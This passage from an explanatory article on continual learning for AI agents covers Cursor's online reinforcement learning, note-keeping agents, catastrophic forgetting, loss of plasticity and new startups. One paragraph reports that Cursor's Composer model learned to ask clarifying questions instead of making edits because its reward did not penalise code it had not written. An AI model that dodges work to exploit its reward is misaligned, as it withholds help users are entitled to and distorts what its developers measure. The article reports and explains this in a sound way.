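Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators. Javed replied that engineers have to build those simulators, compare them with real roads and repair them. He would rather the agent learn its own world model and correct it from experience. A company with thousands of cars can afford the engineers, but the owner of one shop can't, so his argument is most convincing for local details that keep changing.

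It shows that an agent needs information its training didn't contain, but not that this information has to go into the weights. If a supplier stops delivering on Fridays, the assistant can read this in an email and make a note. Silver and Sutton count such changes within the context as learning from experience in a footnote. Sutton was stricter in the interview. When Huang mentioned that assistants remember things about their users, Sutton answered that the assistants' weights never change.

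Javed accepted that context can hold some of what an agent learns. But he described people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. They can learn to walk again by watching their feet, but this takes two or three years of practice that no written note could replace. It is less clear how much of running a shop requires this kind of practice, and how much only requires remembering facts such as the delivery days.

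### A sign of success during ordinary use

A question-answering model usually doesn't find out whether its answer helped. The company Cursor, which makes software for programmers, gets around this by watching what users do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with a simple rule: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

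0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of other things, such as the size of the suggestion.

Cursor repeatedly releases a version of its code-suggestion model, collects users' reactions and updates the weights. In 2025 it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update, and the model handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming programmers used the editor equally often, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

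Cursor considered training a separate model to predict whether a user would accept a suggestion, but chose a policy-gradient method instead. Jain presumes that the Tab model learned to estimate the chance of acceptance internally. A commercial product can therefore learn from grounded rewards without a separate critic, at least when the result arrives within seconds.

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company can release new weights as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself.

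Cursor comes close to continual learning, but it still alternates between collecting data and training. Its engineers also decide what counts as success and test each version before releasing it. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that most self-improving agents depend on fixed procedures like these, and that an agent should be able to evaluate and adapt how it learns.

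Javed agreed that Cursor's models learn continually, but he disliked that they learn from everyone at once. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others. Pooling is hard to avoid. Jackson and colleagues say their reward is so noisy that they need large batches of data. An open-source demonstration, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, shows where some of the noise can come from. It counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even though the user may have been interrupted. Such errors matter less over millions of suggestions, but a single shop owner would react to far fewer.

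### Tracing a result back to its cause

Composer's users usually react within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work longer before anyone checks the result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer. They are still adapting their method to this. A shop assistant may have to wait weeks for feedback.

Suppose the assistant takes 100 actions a day, and a decision pays off 30 days later. With a discount rate of 0.99 per action, the payoff is discounted to almost nothing (0.99³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³). If the same rate applies per day, the payoff keeps 74% of its value (0.99³⁰). A designer can also bring the rate per action closer to 1, but the return then includes the effects of thousands of other actions and of events such as a heatwave. This makes it hard to tell what the original decision contributed.

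One remedy is to learn and plan in larger units. Silver and Sutton point to earlier work on "options", which let an agent treat a whole course of action, such as finding a new supplier, as one step. Designers often choose these units, but Sutton and Javed want agents to discover their own. MuZero learned a world model and planned with it, so Sutton's claim to Sequoia that the field has no examples of an agent doing this is wrong as stated. Javed's narrower claim, that no agent does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

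Written explanations help here, as they do in GEPA. If a customer writes that the drinks from 3 March were out of date, the assistant can look up the order and find the mistake from a single complaint. But when customers stop coming without saying why, the assistant may have to do something differently and compare the results to find out the reason.

### Trying unproven actions

Prompted models tend to explore too little, as the experiments with buttons showed. How much an agent should explore depends partly on how long it can use what it learns. Suppose a trial order from a new supplier costs $50 and has a 10% chance of saving $5 a day. If the assistant has 30 days left, the expected saving is $15, so the trial isn't worth the money. With a year left, the expected saving is about $183, so it is. An assistant that forgets everything at the end of the day should never try the supplier, so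 the value of exploring depends on both a long stream and a lasting memory.

An agent can also stop learning by being too cautious. When the Tab model shows nothing, Cursor doesn't find out whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If the model stopped making suggestions in a rare programming language, it might never start again, even after becoming good at that language. Composer developed a related problem. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming less common and changed the reward.

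A programmer can dismiss a bad code suggestion in a moment, but a bad supplier could cost a shop a week's sales. The shop assistant would therefore have to limit its trials to small sums and actions it can reverse. It can't learn by trial and error when a single mistake would be too expensive, so for those decisions it needs other people's experience.

### Keeping lessons as text

Developers can have the agent keep notes, as in Project Vend, instead of changing its weights. Shinn and colleagues tested an early version of this in *Reflexion* (2023). After a failed attempt, a language model wrote an explanation of what had gone wrong, and the software added it to the prompt for the next attempt. With up to 12 attempts at each task, one agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. However, it was repeating the same tasks, so even a lesson that worked for only one task was useful.

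Newer systems keep notes that should also help with new tasks, as they did in the website study described earlier. But notes can deteriorate as they grow. In an example from *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model that repeatedly rewrote all its notes cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. The paper's own method adds and edits separate entries instead, so one bad revision can't erase the rest.

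An agent also has to act on its notes, which Luna, the shopkeeper in San Francisco, did only after a reminder.

### Learning new skills without losing old ones

An agent that learns by changing its weights doesn't have to find and reread notes, but the same weights hold everything else the model can do, so training on something new can damage older abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, an assistant trained on one supplier's ordering system might get worse at writing emails. Javed says that updating a whole model on one example at a time causes this kind of forgetting, and that Cursor avoids it by using large batches from many users.

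How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Some versions imitated given answers, and others learned through GRPO with a reward for success. They then tested all the versions on unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and programming. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reward had forgotten much less.

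The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y) / π(y)]

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and the sum is over possible answers y. Suppose the assistant has to confirm an order, and either a short message or a formal one would be correct. The table shows how often each model sends each message.

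| Version | Short | Formal | Wrong | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| Imitates formal messages | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.20 |
| Rewarded for either correct message | 82.5% | 16.5% | 1% | 1.18 |

Both trained versions are right 99% of the time, but imitation training also needlessly removed the model's habit of writing short messages. Reward training works on answers the model already gives, so it tends to settle on correct answers close to the model's existing habits.

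The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition test and 71% in the language models. The image test also showed that reward isn't essential for limiting forgetting. When the researchers chose examples to keep the divergence as small as possible, imitation led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitating the answers of a model trained with reward worked about as well as reward training itself.

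*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also needs no explicit reward. The same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees an expert's demonstration in its prompt. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. This trains into the model's weights something it can already do with help from its context.

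The researchers show that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

r = ln[π(y | x, c) / π(y | x)]

where x is the task, y is the answer and c is the demonstration. If seeing the demonstration raises the probability of offering a refund from 20% to 60%, offering a refund earns ln 3, or about 1.10. The model generates this reward itself, but the information in it comes from the expert.

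When one model learned three skills in sequence this way, it kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary imitation, performance on a skill dropped as soon as training on another began. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a related method balanced learning a programming task against forgetting better than GRPO did. These results are encouraging for an assistant whose owner sometimes shows it what to do. But an assistant might have to learn far more than three skills in a year, and somebody has to provide the demonstrations.

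### Staying able to learn

A network can remember old skills and still become worse at learning new ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, *Nature*, 2024) tested for it with pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures. The researchers tested it on 200 other pictures, then gave it a new pair to learn. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy on new pairs would mean the network was losing its ability to learn.

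On early pairs, the networks reached accuracies of up to 88%. By the 2,000th pair, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and sometimes did worse. In other experiments, many of a network's units, its small processing elements, had become inactive or nearly identical.

Reinforcement learning had the same problem. A simulated ant-like robot trained with PPO improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode because it had trained for too long, even though its surroundings had not changed.

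The researchers' solution, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. It keeps a running score u of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, and the sum is over its outgoing weights, which carry that output forward. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights that add up to 2 contributes 1. A unit with an output of 0.01 and the same weights contributes 0.02, so it is more likely to be replaced. The algorithm gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0, so the new unit can't disrupt the network at first. It also protects the new unit from replacement for a while, because a unit whose outgoing weights are all 0 would otherwise be replaced again at once.

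The algorithm rarely replaces units. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. This was enough to keep the networks learning throughout the image tests. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the robot improving. On the ImageNet pairs, the penalty alone prevented the decline, although continual backpropagation did better.

Dohare and colleagues couldn't run such a study on large language models because a single training run would have cost millions of dollars. In one of their tests, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. Dohare and colleagues also say the problem may not appear when a network learns only a few tasks. If Cursor released new weights every five hours for a year, it would make about 1,750 updates. That is close to the number of image tasks, but the updates all cover similar work,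 so the comparison is weak evidence about whether Composer will lose plasticity.

Sutton told Sequoia that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning rate, which the system would also learn, so that most weights hardly change in response to a new example. The system would also keep adding random new units, as in continual backpropagation. The *Nature* experiments support adding new units, but they tested the ability to learn new tasks, not the memory of old ones. Javed added that developers couldn't simply apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from the beginning, so that it could learn how to learn at the same time.

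### Notes or new weights?

For most of what a shop assistant needs to remember, notes look like the better choice for now. If the assistant wrote 200 words of notes a day, it would have 73,000 words after a year, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Some current models can read that much at once, but rereading it for each of 50 decisions a day would use 5 million tokens daily. Searching for the relevant notes uses fewer tokens, though the search can miss the one that matters. Knowledge stored in the model's weights doesn't need to be reread, but training the weights takes computation, and each new version needs testing.

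Mistakes are also easier to undo in text. If the agent wrongly notes that a supplier is unreliable, the owner can spot the error and delete the note. A developer can undo a harmful change to the weights by restoring an earlier version, but this also removes everything useful the model has learned since. Developers can also move notes to a new model, but they usually can't directly transfer changes to the old model's weights.

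The experiment with demonstrations gives some idea of how much text in the prompt can help. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right tool for 42% of requests without help and for all of them with a suitable demonstration in its prompt. This is close to the best case, because the researchers supplied the right demonstration every time, while an assistant with a year of notes would have to find the right one itself.

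Updating the weights has a clearer advantage over keeping notes when a lesson is hard to put into words. The Tab model learned when to stay silent from a very large number of small reactions, which nobody could have captured in a list of rules. An agent could keep new facts in notes and train on skills it has practised many times. Self-distillation is one way to move a lesson from context to weights, but it hasn't yet been tested over months of work in one place.

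### Two companies betting on continual learning

Sutton and Javed told Sequoia that they plan for Oak Lab to start with a handful of people and hope to develop much better continual learning methods within a couple of years. Their long-term target is a trillion-weight model that learns continuously on 20 watts. Javed said that this is impossible with current technology but could be feasible in five to ten years. He also expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first, which he thinks will discourage large AI companies from trying them.

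David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver registered the company in November 2025 and wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" through trial and error. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* later cited a *Financial Times* report that he was raising about $1 billion in a round led by Sequoia, the firm that interviewed Sutton and Javed.

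In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing infrastructure (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it was worth $5 billion and had added six people it calls cofounders (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led the studies in which a computer searched for its own learning rules. The valuation shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that an agent can learn this way for a year without forgetting what it knew or losing its ability to learn.
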